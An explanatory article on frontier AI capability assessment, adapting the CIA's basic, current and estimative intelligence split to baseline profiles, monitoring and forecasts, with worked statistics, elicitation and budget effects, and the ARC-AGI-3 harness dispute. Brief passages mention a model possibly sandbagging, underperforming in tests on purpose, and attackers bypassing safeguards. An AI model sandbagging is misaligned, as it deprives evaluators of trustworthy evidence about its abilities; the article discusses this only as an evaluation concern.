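# Assessing frontier AI capabilities in three layers: baseline profile, current monitoring and forward estimates

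## Where the three-part division comes from and what it means for AI

An assessment of frontier AI capabilities is a judgement about what the most advanced general-purpose AI systems can do. Developers make these assessments before they release a product, and government institutes, independent testing groups and forecasters make them too. Readers usually want to know what a system can do in general, what has changed lately, or what systems will probably be able to do later. The evidence for these differs a good deal. A test from last month is direct evidence of what a system could do then, weaker evidence of what it can do after an update, and evidence of what a successor will do next year only if several further assumptions hold.

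Intelligence agencies have the same difficulty with foreign countries, and since the mid-twentieth century American analysts have divided their work into basic, current and estimative intelligence. In an assessment of AI, basic intelligence becomes a baseline profile, which describes a system's abilities across many areas. The profile should stay valid for months, and analysts revise it on a schedule. Current intelligence becomes current monitoring, a frequently updated record of new models, scores, corrections and incidents that analysts compare with the profile. (In AI safety, "monitoring" often means watching a system while it runs, which is a different activity.) Estimative intelligence becomes a forward estimate, a dated, probabilistic statement about a capability that nobody has yet observed.

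### The CIA's account

All three are types of what the CIA calls finished intelligence. Raw information may be fragmentary, contradictory or wrong, and it becomes finished intelligence once analysts have evaluated and interpreted it for a decision-maker. By that standard, a table of AI test scores is still mostly raw information.

The CIA's *History of the World Factbook* (2020) defines basic intelligence as the fundamental, factual information on a topic, current intelligence as reports on new developments, and estimative intelligence as a judgement on probable outcomes. The agency's standard example of basic intelligence was *The World Factbook*, a reference work on the countries of the world. For current intelligence, the example is the President's Daily Brief, a classified digest for the president and a few senior officials. For estimative intelligence, it is the National Intelligence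 Estimates, formal papers on how some foreign situation will probably develop.

The agency has described basic, current and estimative intelligence as informing one another in both directions, so the 2020 history's comparison to a pyramid with the basic kind at the bottom is a little too simple. People who follow the news need the reference work to make sense of it, and they send back corrections. Estimators need both the reference work and the current news. When they change their overall reading of a country, for example by concluding that its government may fall within the year, the compilers of the reference work learn what to research next and the people following the news learn what to watch for.

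### Kent's three elements

The three-part division goes back to Sherman Kent's *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy* (1949, reissued 1966), whose contents list divides the subject into a "Descriptive Element", a "Reportorial Element" and a "Speculative-Evaluative Element". Kent was a Yale historian who served in the Office of Strategic Services, the US intelligence agency of the Second World War, and later ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates for fifteen years. In *Analysis and Policy*, Davis (1992) judged the book to be probably the most influential ever written on US intelligence analysis, but added that most CIA analysts knew its themes more from conversation than from careful reading.

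*The Content of Intelligence*, a paper from the CIA's files, has nearly the same chapter titles and explains each element in detail. The descriptive element is encyclopedic. For a road, a good wartime handbook logged the surface, width, curves and bridges kilometre by kilometre, so that a transport officer could work out how many heavy vehicles could use it before it broke up. But such handbooks could still leave out important facts. The officer in charge of unloading at Algiers had detailed data on the port, but no one had told him that wine barrels and straw bales covered almost every square yard of the docks. He also removed the wings from a shipment of fighter aircraft because he did not know how wide the streets to the airfield were, though at least one route turned out to be wide enough. A reference work can lack a fact only because nobody thought to ask for it, and a profile of an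 AI system has the same weakness.

Description has another defect, which is that it "involves stopping the clock and the clock cannot be stopped". Hence the reportorial element. The paper lists eight headings under which a country might change, from personalities and geography to morals and science, and then concedes that nobody can watch all of it. Analysts should follow only what bears on a national problem that has already come up or seems to be on its way. Change in either direction counts: an army that demobilises is as much news as one that arms. (In AI, a score that its publisher corrects downwards is as much news as a record.)

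To illustrate the speculative-evaluative element, the author makes up a country, Great Frusina, and works through what an analyst would need to know to foresee its conduct. The analyst assesses how much influence it could exert in a dispute and where it is vulnerable, and from these infers what it is likely to do. An analyst can't usefully calculate a country's potential without first specifying the adversary, the time, the place and the probable means. Almost the same condition applies to AI, because nobody can answer "How capable will AI be?" until someone specifies the task, the tools, the budget and the date.

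The CIA soon set up offices to match Kent's three-part division. *Back to the Future* (Margolis, 2020), an article in the agency's journal, reports that by 1951 its main analytic office had split into an Office of Research and Reports for basic research, an Office of Current Intelligence and an Office of National Estimates. The intelligence agencies later added a fourth kind of intelligence, warning, which centers on communicating a threat directly.

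Margolis also objects that the scheme defines current intelligence by timescale, basic intelligence by the type of work involved and warning by its purpose. The categories therefore overlap, and a current report can also look ahead and carry a warning. This objection seems right, and it is a good reason to treat the three layers as questions that one document may address together. The layers are still worth keeping because the questions remain distinct. Margolis's own examples, all about China's nuclear programme in the 1960s, support this. An analyst would need different evidence to determine the size and makeup of the arsenal, what device Beijing had tested the day before and where the programme was going.

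His proposed replacement sorts analysis by two sources of uncertainty: ignorance of things one could in principle find out, and natural variability, which no amount of knowledge removes. The distinction is also useful for AI. More testing reduces the ignorance in a baseline profile but helps much less with a forward estimate, because much of the uncertainty there is about events that have not happened.

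### The World Factbook and the speed of a baseline

The history of the Factbook is evidence against treating basic intelligence as slow and current intelligence as fast.

The Factbook grew out of joint Army and Navy country studies, which American intelligence chiefs set up in 1943 after the surprise attack on Pearl Harbor. It began as a classified publication in 1962, and the CIA issued an unclassified version in 1971. The public could get it in print from 1975 (Kaur, 2026, *CIA terminates its World Factbook, overthrowing reference regime*). It was renamed *The World Factbook* in 1981 and went online in 1997.

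For most of the period before 2001, the Factbook came out once a year. According to the CIA, staff began updating the website more often in November 2001, and for many years they normally did so every two weeks. From late 2010 they updated it weekly. On February 4, 2026, the agency announced in *Spotlighting The World Factbook as We Bid a Fond Farewell* (2026) that the publication "has sunset". It gave no advance notice, and Kaur found no explanation in the announcement.

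The Factbook remained basic intelligence even as the interval between updates shrank from a year to a week, because people used it to learn what a country was like, not to follow recent events there. Many of its figures came from sources that report only once a year. In the first week of August 2024, the CIA's weekly log, *What's New*, announced a batch of new economic data for 2023. The agency also advised against combining old editions into a time series. Sources, definitions and accounting methods had changed between editions, so a series of old baselines does not necessarily show a trend.

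A baseline still has to be updated quickly to be any good. *Eulogy for the CIA Factbook* (*Los Angeles Times*, 2026) points out that the Factbook's final edition continued to list Ali Khamenei as Iran's supreme leader after US-Israeli strikes killed him in March 2026. One of the most basic facts about a large country was wrong after less than two months without maintenance. One publication is thin evidence for a general rule about intelligence, but it is enough to show that the question a reader uses a baseline to answer is separate from how often the baseline is updated.

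### The same division applied to an AI model

A model is the trained network, a very large set of numbers that a computer uses to turn an input into an output. A system is what people use, and it consists of the model, its instructions, its tools and any safeguards the developer has added. The software that gives a model tools, memory and a way to act is called a harness, or scaffold. A model that fails at a programming task when it can only write text may complete the same task when a harness lets it run its code and read the error messages.

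A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Elicitation is testers' effort to get a model's best performance, for instance by rewriting the instructions or improving the harness. The inference budget is the limit on what a system may use for a task, measured in time, attempts, money or tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). A capability claim is a statement that a given system, with given tools and a given budget, completes a given class of tasks at a given rate.

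A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or government has said in advance that it will act. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives an example from developers' safety frameworks: the ability to help people with a basic technical background create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under such a framework, assessors focus on whether a model has any of the abilities the framework lists, and the developer uses their findings to decide about further development or release.

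For example, an invented model called Heron might be assessed on a single ability, repairing software faults. Its baseline profile might include the following entry, also with invented numbers. With a code editor, a command line and at most $10 per task, Heron repairs 60% of the faults that take a skilled programmer an hour and 15% of those that take a full day.

This week's monitoring might add that the developer released a new harness on Tuesday, and that Heron repairs 68% of the hour-long faults with it. The benchmark's maintainers also withdrew twelve defective tasks on Wednesday, so the 68% may need correcting.

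A forward estimate might be a 70% probability that, by June 30, 2027, some system on public sale will repair at least half of the day-long faults for $10 each.

All three statements concern the repair of software by AI, and a careless summary could run them together as "AI can now do most programming, and soon all of it". But they go wrong in different ways. Testers can refute the entry in the profile if they rerun the tasks under the same conditions and get a rate far from 60%. The item about Tuesday is false if the developer released nothing, or if the 68% came from different tasks. The 70% is compatible with either outcome in June 2027, and it takes a whole series of such estimates to find out whether the forecaster's numbers deserve trust. (Kent himself worried about how analysts put probabilities into words, and wrote an essay on it in 1964.)

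The three layers inform one another, as they do at the CIA. Without the 60% in the baseline profile, nobody could tell whether the 68% found in current monitoring was a change. If the new rate holds up, it goes into the profile at the next revision. The estimate about day-long faults is a reason to write more day-long tasks now, while systems still fail at most of them.

### Where the analogy is weak

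A baseline profile of an AI system can rest on experiments, which the compilers of a country handbook could hardly ever run. Anyone with access to the system can give it a task, then repeat the same task a hundred more times. States, by contrast, conceal things, and *The Content of Intelligence* mentions the Japanese shallow-water torpedo as an example of successful concealment. Some researchers worry that a model might also conceal its abilities by underperforming in tests on purpose, though testers could still repeat and vary the test.

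Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a system's capabilities but not an upper bound. A successful repair shows that Heron can fix that fault, but after a failed attempt, it remains possible that a better harness or a more patient tester would have got the repair. Their claim may be a bit strong, because a skilled team that tries hard and fails has surely learned something, though well short of proof that Heron can't make the repair. Barnett and Thiergart also deny that evaluations can reliably forecast what future models will do. If they are right, a forward estimate needs evidence and argument beyond the latest test results.

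Elicitation has no close counterpart in the study of countries. Studying a port more closely does not change the port, but a tester who builds a better harness both learns more about the model and assembles a more capable system. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the possibility that tests fail to elicit a system's full capabilities among the issues that complicate comparison between models and over time.

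An AI capability assessment also leaves out intention, whereas Great Frusina's influence included its will to use what it had. The assessment covers what a system can do, but not who might misuse it or which safeguards stand in their way. For this reason among others, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cautions that evaluation results alone cannot express risk.

The CIA paper distinguishes relatively changeless things such as terrain and climate from changeable ones such as population and more transient ones such as governments. An AI profile contains nothing as lasting as terrain, because developers replace their models within months. A serious objection to the whole scheme is that a baseline may therefore age too fast to be worth compiling. Replacement also weakens the connection between the layers. An estimate about China in 1970 concerned the same country that the handbook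 described, whereas an estimate about AI a year from now mostly concerns systems that nobody has finished building. It therefore depends on companies' plans and budgets as well as on anything a tester can measure today.

### Whether AI organisations use the scheme

As of October 2026, no AI developer, government institute or independent evaluator appears to publish its assessments under the three names or trace its methods to them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* combines results from two years of testing in areas that matter for national security and public safety. A reader can sort its contents into descriptions of what systems do and accounts of how that has changed, but the institute itself presents the report as an analysis of trends.

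The AI field has adopted techniques from intelligence analysis more readily than this division of labour. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting field, cites the CIA's *Tradecraft Primer* (2009), a manual of structured analytic techniques, alongside work by AI evaluators and forecasters. Developers have organised much of their testing around capability thresholds, which are meant to trigger a decision when a danger comes near. The closest equivalent to a threshold in intelligence is probably warning analysis, which was missing from Kent's original three-part division.

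## Defining the capability claim before testing

A capability threshold usually describes an ability in ordinary language, as loosely as everyday questions about AI such as "can it program?" Testers have to turn this wording into a capability claim before they can test it, and the choices they make can change the result by tens of percentage points.

Before testing whether Heron, the invented model, can repair software, the testers have to say which version they mean, because developers often change the model behind a product name. They also have to say whether its safeguards are on. They need to define the task population, which is all the tasks the claim covers, such as faults that take a skilled programmer an hour to repair. They also have to specify the harness, the inference budget and the date.

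The scorer is the person, model or program that determines whether an attempt succeeded. For software tasks, it is often a set of unit tests, which are short programs that check whether the repaired code behaves correctly. A repair can pass these tests even if the project's maintainers would reject it.

A success rate is of little use without the number of attempts it covers. If Heron has a 30% chance of repairing a certain fault on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has a 97% chance of repairing it at least once in ten attempts, so a report could correctly give either figure.

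### Costa's accounting identity

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, an audit of public records on 62 AI systems, puts these dependencies into one equation. Without its subscripts it is:

Y = h(θ; p, r, j) + ε

| Symbol | Meaning | For Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Y | the observed score | 60% |
| m, t | the model and the date of the observation | Heron on October 1, 2026 |
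| θ | the underlying ability of model m at date t, possibly several abilities | its skill at repairing software |
| b, v | the benchmark and its version | the fault collection, before its maintainers withdrew twelve tasks |
| h | how version v of benchmark b turns ability into a score | easier faults would turn the same skill into a higher score |
| p | the protocol, meaning the instructions and the harness | a code editor and a command line |
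| r | the inference budget | $10 per attempt |
| j | the judge, or scoring procedure | unit tests |
| ε | error, including luck | Heron repairs a fault on Monday and fails at it on Tuesday |

Costa calls this an accounting identity and doesn't fit it to data. Nobody can observe θ alone, because every score depends on a particular test, protocol, budget and judge. The equation is most useful as a checklist for comparing two scores. If only m differs, the gap is evidence about the models, but if v differs too, someone has to link the two versions first. Because ε absorbs whatever the other terms miss, the equation can't be false, and only experiments can show how much each variable matters.

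### The tasks in the test and the tasks they stand for

A claim about hour-long faults in general covers more than the hundred or so that Heron attempted. NIST's *New Report* (2026), which summarizes the US standards institute's publication AI 800-3, separates accuracy on the questions in the test (benchmark accuracy) from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions (generalized accuracy). The estimate may be the same for both, but the uncertainty differs.

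Suppose Heron attempts 100 faults ten times each. It succeeds in 90% of attempts on the 50 easy faults and 30% on the 50 hard ones, so its average is 60%. For these 100 faults, the only uncertainty comes from chance variation between attempts. The variance of one attempt is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 on the easy faults and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 on the hard ones, or 0.15 on average. Over 1,000 attempts, the standard error is √(0.15/1,000), about 1.2 percentage points, and the 95% interval is 60% plus or minus 2.4 points.

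If the claim covers hour-long faults in general, the uncertainty also depends on which faults happened to be chosen for the test. Heron's success rate has a variance of 0.09 across faults, and the test has only 100 faults. The standard error becomes √(0.09/100 + 0.15/1,000), about 3.2 points, and the interval widens to plus or minus 6.4 points.

More attempts at the same faults would barely narrow the wider interval. With 100 attempts at each fault, it would shrink only to plus or minus 5.9 points. One attempt at each of 1,000 different faults would shrink it to plus or minus 3.0 points, but this would require collecting 900 more faults. A competing system that scores 65% on the original 100 faults is very probably better at those faults. It is less clear whether it is better at hour-long faults in general, particularly if the two systems succeed on different ones.

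Averages can also hide how a system fails. NIST describes a group of language models that averaged roughly 83% on each of two sets of questions: word problems about small tables of data, and judgements about whether logical statements were valid. On the table problems, the models' results varied less when they repeated a question but more from one question to another. A user who can learn which questions to avoid would prefer that pattern.

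All of these intervals assume that the tasks were drawn at random from the population. If the hundred faults come from popular open-source projects, the 6.4 points apply at best to projects of that kind, and no formula can extend them to a bank's private code.

### What each type of assessment can support

The Frontier Model Forum describes three common types of assessment for dangerous capabilities. One of these, the relative capability assessment, compares a new model with one the developer has already assessed, mostly on benchmarks. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model already judged safe to release, the developer can infer that it probably adds no new biological risk. This approach takes few resources and is reasonable for a model well behind the frontier. It is much less informative for a model that scores higher than any before it, especially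 near a threshold, where a small gain on a benchmark could correspond to an important new ability.

In a bottleneck assessment, experts first name an obstacle that keeps most people from causing severe harm, such as a lack of laboratory skill. Testers then check whether the model can help a novice overcome it. If the model fails, that is evidence that the obstacle still stands, as long as the experts chose the right one. The Forum warns that a model that fails to devise new biological threats could still help an attacker in untested ways, and that an attacker might combine two models that each fail alone.

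Threat simulation assessments depend less on such guesses. Participants work through a large part of an attack scenario in a safe form, some with the model and some without it, and the testers compare their success rates to estimate how much the model helps. These studies are slow because they need a realistic but harmless scenario and enough participants to detect a difference. Developers don't always do the three kinds of assessment in order, and sometimes run them in parallel.

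Developers often use these assessments to argue that a model lacks some ability. Elicitation matters most when the model doesn't show the ability in testing, because a better harness might have brought it out.

### Elicitation and the inference budget

According to the Frontier Model Forum, testers should match their effort to what a relevant adversary could realistically do. Some developers keep versions of a model with fewer safety restrictions for testing, because even attackers with modest resources may bypass the restrictions on the public version. Testers also check whether a low score reflects refusals or deliberate underperformance. They leave a margin or give the result an expiry date, because outsiders keep finding better prompts and tools after release.

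In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute measured how much the budget and the rules for using it matter. They ran three successive models from Anthropic (Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks in one simple harness. Each attempt had a limit of between 5 and 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. When the working record grew too long, a summary replaced the older parts (compaction). The model could submit up to 999 answers. In one condition it was told only that its answer had been saved, and in the other it was told whether the answer was right. The team ran five attempts at every task in each condition.

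| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Extended budget | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
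| HealthBench (clinical reasoning) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The rows are hard to compare because the budget for Humanity's Last Exam grew 78-fold and the budget for TerminalBench only 1.4-fold. Assuming steady gains, each tenfold increase in budget adds roughly 6 points on the exam and 9 on TerminalBench, so the small TerminalBench gain doesn't indicate a ceiling. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench when the budget ran out. HealthBench is a clearer case of extra tokens not helping, at least in this harness. The FrontierMath result is based on twelve problems, so 11.7 points amounts to between one and two problems.

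The rules for submitting answers mattered about as much. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 9.3 points without feedback and 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right. That feedback is realistic for a programmer who can run the code, but much less so for someone with an open-ended expert question. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submission was correct, even when the model got no feedback. When they counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. A user who has to pick one answer would see a success rate closer to those lower ones.

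They also divided a fixed budget into ten shorter, independent attempts and counted a task as solved if any of them succeeded. The solve rate rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath, where three of the newer models did worse with the divided budget.

In a further analysis of six benchmarks, including a set of cybersecurity exercises, later models solved a larger share of tasks on all six but used fewer tokens per solved task on only four. A test with a small fixed budget may therefore understate progress, because some of what a newer model can do appears only with a larger budget. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve of scores against budgets and comparing models at matched budgets. Scores at high budgets are relevant to a well-funded attacker, and scores at low budgets to someone with little money. Even the high-budget scores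 are lower bounds, since the researchers tried only one general-purpose harness and no elaborate search methods.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games without instructions. Its score compares how many actions a system needs with how many human players need. On September 3, 2026, the nonprofit behind it published two headline scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

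ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) attributes them to different harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

The two headline figures also differ in reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts. The 62.7% comes from the "max" setting and the 99.9% from "high".

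| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| high | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| none | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

At equal effort, the harness accounts for a difference of 36 points at "max" and 45 at "high". In Costa's notation, only p and r changed, while m, b, v, j and t stayed the same. The higher-scoring runs also cost less, so extra spending doesn't explain Astra's gains.

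Under its testing policy, ARC Prize uses a single run, with no averaging. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at "low" effort, half of what it scored with no reasoning, and one run of each is too few to tell whether the difference was due to chance. The same policy caps spending at $10,000 per run, but every published Astra cost is above that, so it is unclear which limit applied.

OpenAI had already argued in July that the generic harness was the problem. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and enabling compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher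 scores, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra later suggested the same conclusion.

ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it allows comparison between companies, and because it believes a future general intelligence should manage under those conditions. OpenAI replies that it trains and deploys its models with their reasoning retained. The Provider Adapter result seems the better guide to what people can do with Astra, since developers can use the same features. The Standard result is better for comparing Astra with a rival tested the same way, though an identical interface may still handicap some models more than others.

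A harness built for one particular game is different. The Decoder, a news site, reports that Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known environment with a hand-crafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Much of the 97.1% was presumably due to the work of the people who wrote the harness.

Many readers saw Astra's 99.9% next to Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026) points out that the like-for-like figure for Astra is 62.7%. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same mistaken comparison.

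### Why a capability finding is not yet a risk finding

Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of questions about problems in a virology laboratory. To estimate the risk from that score, an analyst needs to know who might misuse the model, what they could do without it, and what else they would need. The Frontier Model Forum notes that benchmarks leave out obstacles such as restricted access to hazardous materials and specialised facilities. If 30% of novices finished a simulated attack with the model and 28% finished it with a search engine, the model would have added little in that scenario, however well it did on the questions. Conversely, a model with a mediocre score might still help a group that already had everything else it needed.

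Testers who used a version of the model with fewer restrictions need separate evidence of how hard it is to get the same help from the public product.

### A filled-in claim and how to review it

A complete claim about Heron might read as follows.

> On October 1, 2026, Heron 2.1, with its public safeguards on, repaired 60% of software faults that take a skilled programmer about an hour to fix (95% interval: 54% to 66%). It ran in release 3 of its developer's harness, with a code editor and a command line but no internet access. Each attempt cost at most $10 and ended with one submission. The testers drew 100 faults at random from those reported during 2026 in 40 open-source Python projects, and ran ten attempts at each. A repair counted as successful if it passed unit tests that Heron could not see.

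It is far longer than "Heron can repair software", and a reviewer still has plenty to ask.

- Do these tasks match the decision? Forty Python projects are weak evidence about old banking software.
- Who determined that the faults take an hour? Timed programmers are better evidence than a guess. Even a good human estimate may not predict what is hard for a model, since NIST found only a weak relationship between question-writers' difficulty labels and difficulty for language models.
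- Could Heron have learned the repairs in training? The faults date from 2026, so the reviewer needs to know when its training data end.
- What happens at $1 and at $100? If the rate is still climbing at $10, then 60% describes the budget as much as it describes Heron.
- How often is the scorer wrong? Somebody should read a sample of the repairs that passed, and some that failed.
- Is the interval wide enough? Faults from the same project probably resemble one another, in which case 100 faults carry less information than the calculation assumes.
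- Did the testers fix the conditions before they saw any results, and how many other harnesses did they try?
- Has anyone else repeated the test? In Costa's audit, a single measurement programme supplied 52 of the 71 substantive quantitative results, and Costa warns against treating those as 52 independent replications.

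## Building the baseline profile

A baseline profile combines many capability claims like the one about Heron, with at least one for each area of ability. Its compilers choose the areas and a scale, gather evidence, rate the areas they can, state what they could not rate, and set a date for the next revision. Four published methods differ greatly in how these steps are done.

The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* (2025) lists experts' ratings of the most advanced AI in nine domains. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes testing AI systems and a sample of people on the same tasks. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI with the full range of human mental abilities.) *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) adapts human intelligence tests and adds up ten scores. *General scales unlock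 AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) uses ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels, to rate what each test question demands and infer a model's abilities from the questions it gets right.

| Method | Areas | Scale | Systems rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD indicators | 9 domains | levels 1 to 5, where 5 is full human equivalence | the best of any kind in November 2024 |
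| DeepMind taxonomy | 10 faculties | share of a human sample that the system outperforms | three hypothetical systems |
| AGI definition | 10 abilities, each worth 10% | 0% to 100%, where 100% is a well-educated adult | GPT-4 and GPT-5 |
| ADeLe | 18 dimensions | level of demand at which a model succeeds half the time | 15 language models from early 2025 or before |

### Choosing the areas of ability

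The OECD's nine domains are language; creativity; problem solving; social interaction; knowledge, learning and memory; metacognition and critical thinking; vision; manipulation (handling objects); and robotic intelligence. The last three concern the physical world. Metacognition is keeping track of one's own thinking, for example noticing that one doesn't know something. Burnell and colleagues list eight basic faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning. They add problem solving and social cognition, which combine several of the eight.

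Hendrycks and colleagues divide capabilities into ten areas: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. ADeLe has 11 scales for general capabilities such as logical reasoning, five for fields of knowledge, and two for other things that make a question harder, such as its length.

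These lists overlap but are not the same. The OECD makes creativity its own domain, while Burnell and colleagues leave it out because it is hard to measure objectively, though they cover parts of it elsewhere. They also leave out speed, which depends partly on hardware, while the AGI definition gives it a tenth of the score. ADeLe so far covers only text.

None of the four has an entry for repairing software, so a profile based on any of them would split Heron's main selling point across reasoning, planning and knowledge. Burnell and colleagues caution that tests of faculties can't replace tests of a system on the work it will do. A profile meant for a purchase or safety decision probably needs both kinds of test.

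Psychologists found many of the human abilities on such lists by factor analysis. They give many tests to a large group of people and look at which scores rise and fall together. If people who do well on vocabulary also tend to do well on reading, but are only slightly better than average at mentally rotating shapes, the analysis assigns one underlying factor to the verbal tests and another to the spatial ones. Hendrycks and colleagues take their ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which rests on more than a century of this work.

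*ADeLe: Why It Matters and Why the AI Community Should Adopt It* (ADeLe Team, 2026) argues that factor analysis needs a stable population and a diverse set of tests, and that AI research has neither. If 20 models all score zero on a test of long-range planning, those scores can't correlate with scores on other tests, so no planning factor appears. If half of the next generation can plan, the analysis may find a strong planning factor. Once every model can plan, the factor may vanish again. Human abilities change too slowly for this to matter much in studies of people.

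Analyses of language models have disagreed about the number of factors. The team cites one that found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), another that found a single general factor, and a third that found two. It attributes the disagreement to the changing population of models and the choice of tests, since the two-factor analysis used mostly mathematics and reasoning tests.

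The team also thinks it is inconsistent to say that models have only one to three underlying abilities while calling their abilities uneven, which seems to go too far. If every model knew a lot and remembered little, and models differed only in overall strength, factor analysis would correctly find one factor in those differences, but each model would still look very uneven compared with a person.

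The bigger risk in using the human list for AI is that people may infer too much from a score. Human abilities tend to go together, so a good result on one test is some evidence about related, untested skills. That inference may fail for a model. Zhou and colleagues therefore fix their dimensions in advance, and count two as distinct if many conceivable tasks would require a lot of one but not the other. Their list doesn't depend on which models exist, but it does reflect the judgement of the people who drew it up.

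### Choosing a scale

On the OECD's scales, level 1 covers problems AI solved long ago, and level 5 means AI can reproduce every aspect of the human ability. To be placed at a level, a system must show most of the abilities in its description consistently and reliably. In November 2024 the experts put language; creativity; vision; and knowledge, learning and memory at level 3, and the other five domains at level 2.

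The ratings are close together partly because the experts put what AI had already achieved at the lower levels of each scale and what remained at the upper levels. A 3 for vision and a 3 for language therefore don't mean that AI is equally far from human ability in both. The scales are also inconsistent about hallucination, a language model's tendency to state false information as fact. On the knowledge scale, hallucination is fixed only at level 5, but the metacognition scale requires a system to evaluate its own knowledge critically at level 3. The OECD acknowledges that it may have to harmonise the scales.

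No single system had all nine ratings, so the profile can inform education policy but can't help an employer choose a product. The 3 for creativity comes from AlphaZero, a program that plays board games such as chess, while the OECD rates typical language models at 2. The 2 for problem solving comes from symbolic planning programs. Language models could handle problems stated in everyday words, which is a level 3 ability, but the OECD placed them nearer level 1 for the kinds of problems they could solve.

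Hendrycks and colleagues do rate individual models. Each ability contributes up to 10 percentage points to the total.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
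| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to favour breadth. With these weights, a system with no lasting memory but full marks elsewhere would still score 90%. If they multiplied the ten scores instead of adding them, GPT-5 would get zero. Neither formula is the correct one, and a reader who knows only the 57% can't tell how much it depends on the choice of formula. The score also doesn't mean that developers have done 57% of the work, because the remaining points may be much harder to gain than the earlier ones.

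ADeLe measures the questions instead. As a rule of thumb, one person in 10^(l−1) can answer a question at level l, or one in 100 at level 3 and one in 1,000 at level 4. More exactly, the level is the lowest l at which at least 95% of random groups of 10^l people would include someone who answers correctly. (Zhou and colleagues write "highest", but a larger group is more likely to include a correct answer, so they must mean "lowest".) Zhou and colleagues have not yet calibrated these levels on real people. For the knowledge scales, they thought of the levels as roughly elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education.

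### Comparing AI with people

Google DeepMind has the most explicit plan for a human baseline. People and AI systems would do the same tasks with the same instructions, response format and access to tools. The tasks would be private so that models could not have been trained on the answers, and an independent body would check the tasks and the results. The human sample would be adults with at least an upper secondary education, and it would otherwise be representative of the population. For each faculty, the testers would calculate what percentage of this sample the system outperforms.

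Percentiles are easy to understand but can mislead. A person who scored above the median in all ten faculties would be unusual, even though a system with the same scores may sound average. If the faculties were independent, only about one person in 1,000 would score that well. The true proportion is higher because human abilities are correlated, but it is still small.

The education requirement also limits the conclusions the comparison can support. A system could outperform 99% of the sample at laboratory biology and still be worse than nearly every working biologist, since biologists make up far less than 1% of adults. A hospital needs a comparison with doctors, while someone assessing misuse would rather know how novices perform with and without the system. Once a system outperforms everyone in the sample, its percentile can't rise any further, even if the system improves.

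It is also unclear what counts as the same conditions. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts work and people will use them together anyway. They admit that a better harness can make a model appear more intelligent, much as a calculator might for a person. A profile can at least state which tools were available to the people compared with the model.

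This plan has no results yet. Burnell and colleagues illustrate it with invented profiles and find large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

### From test results to ratings

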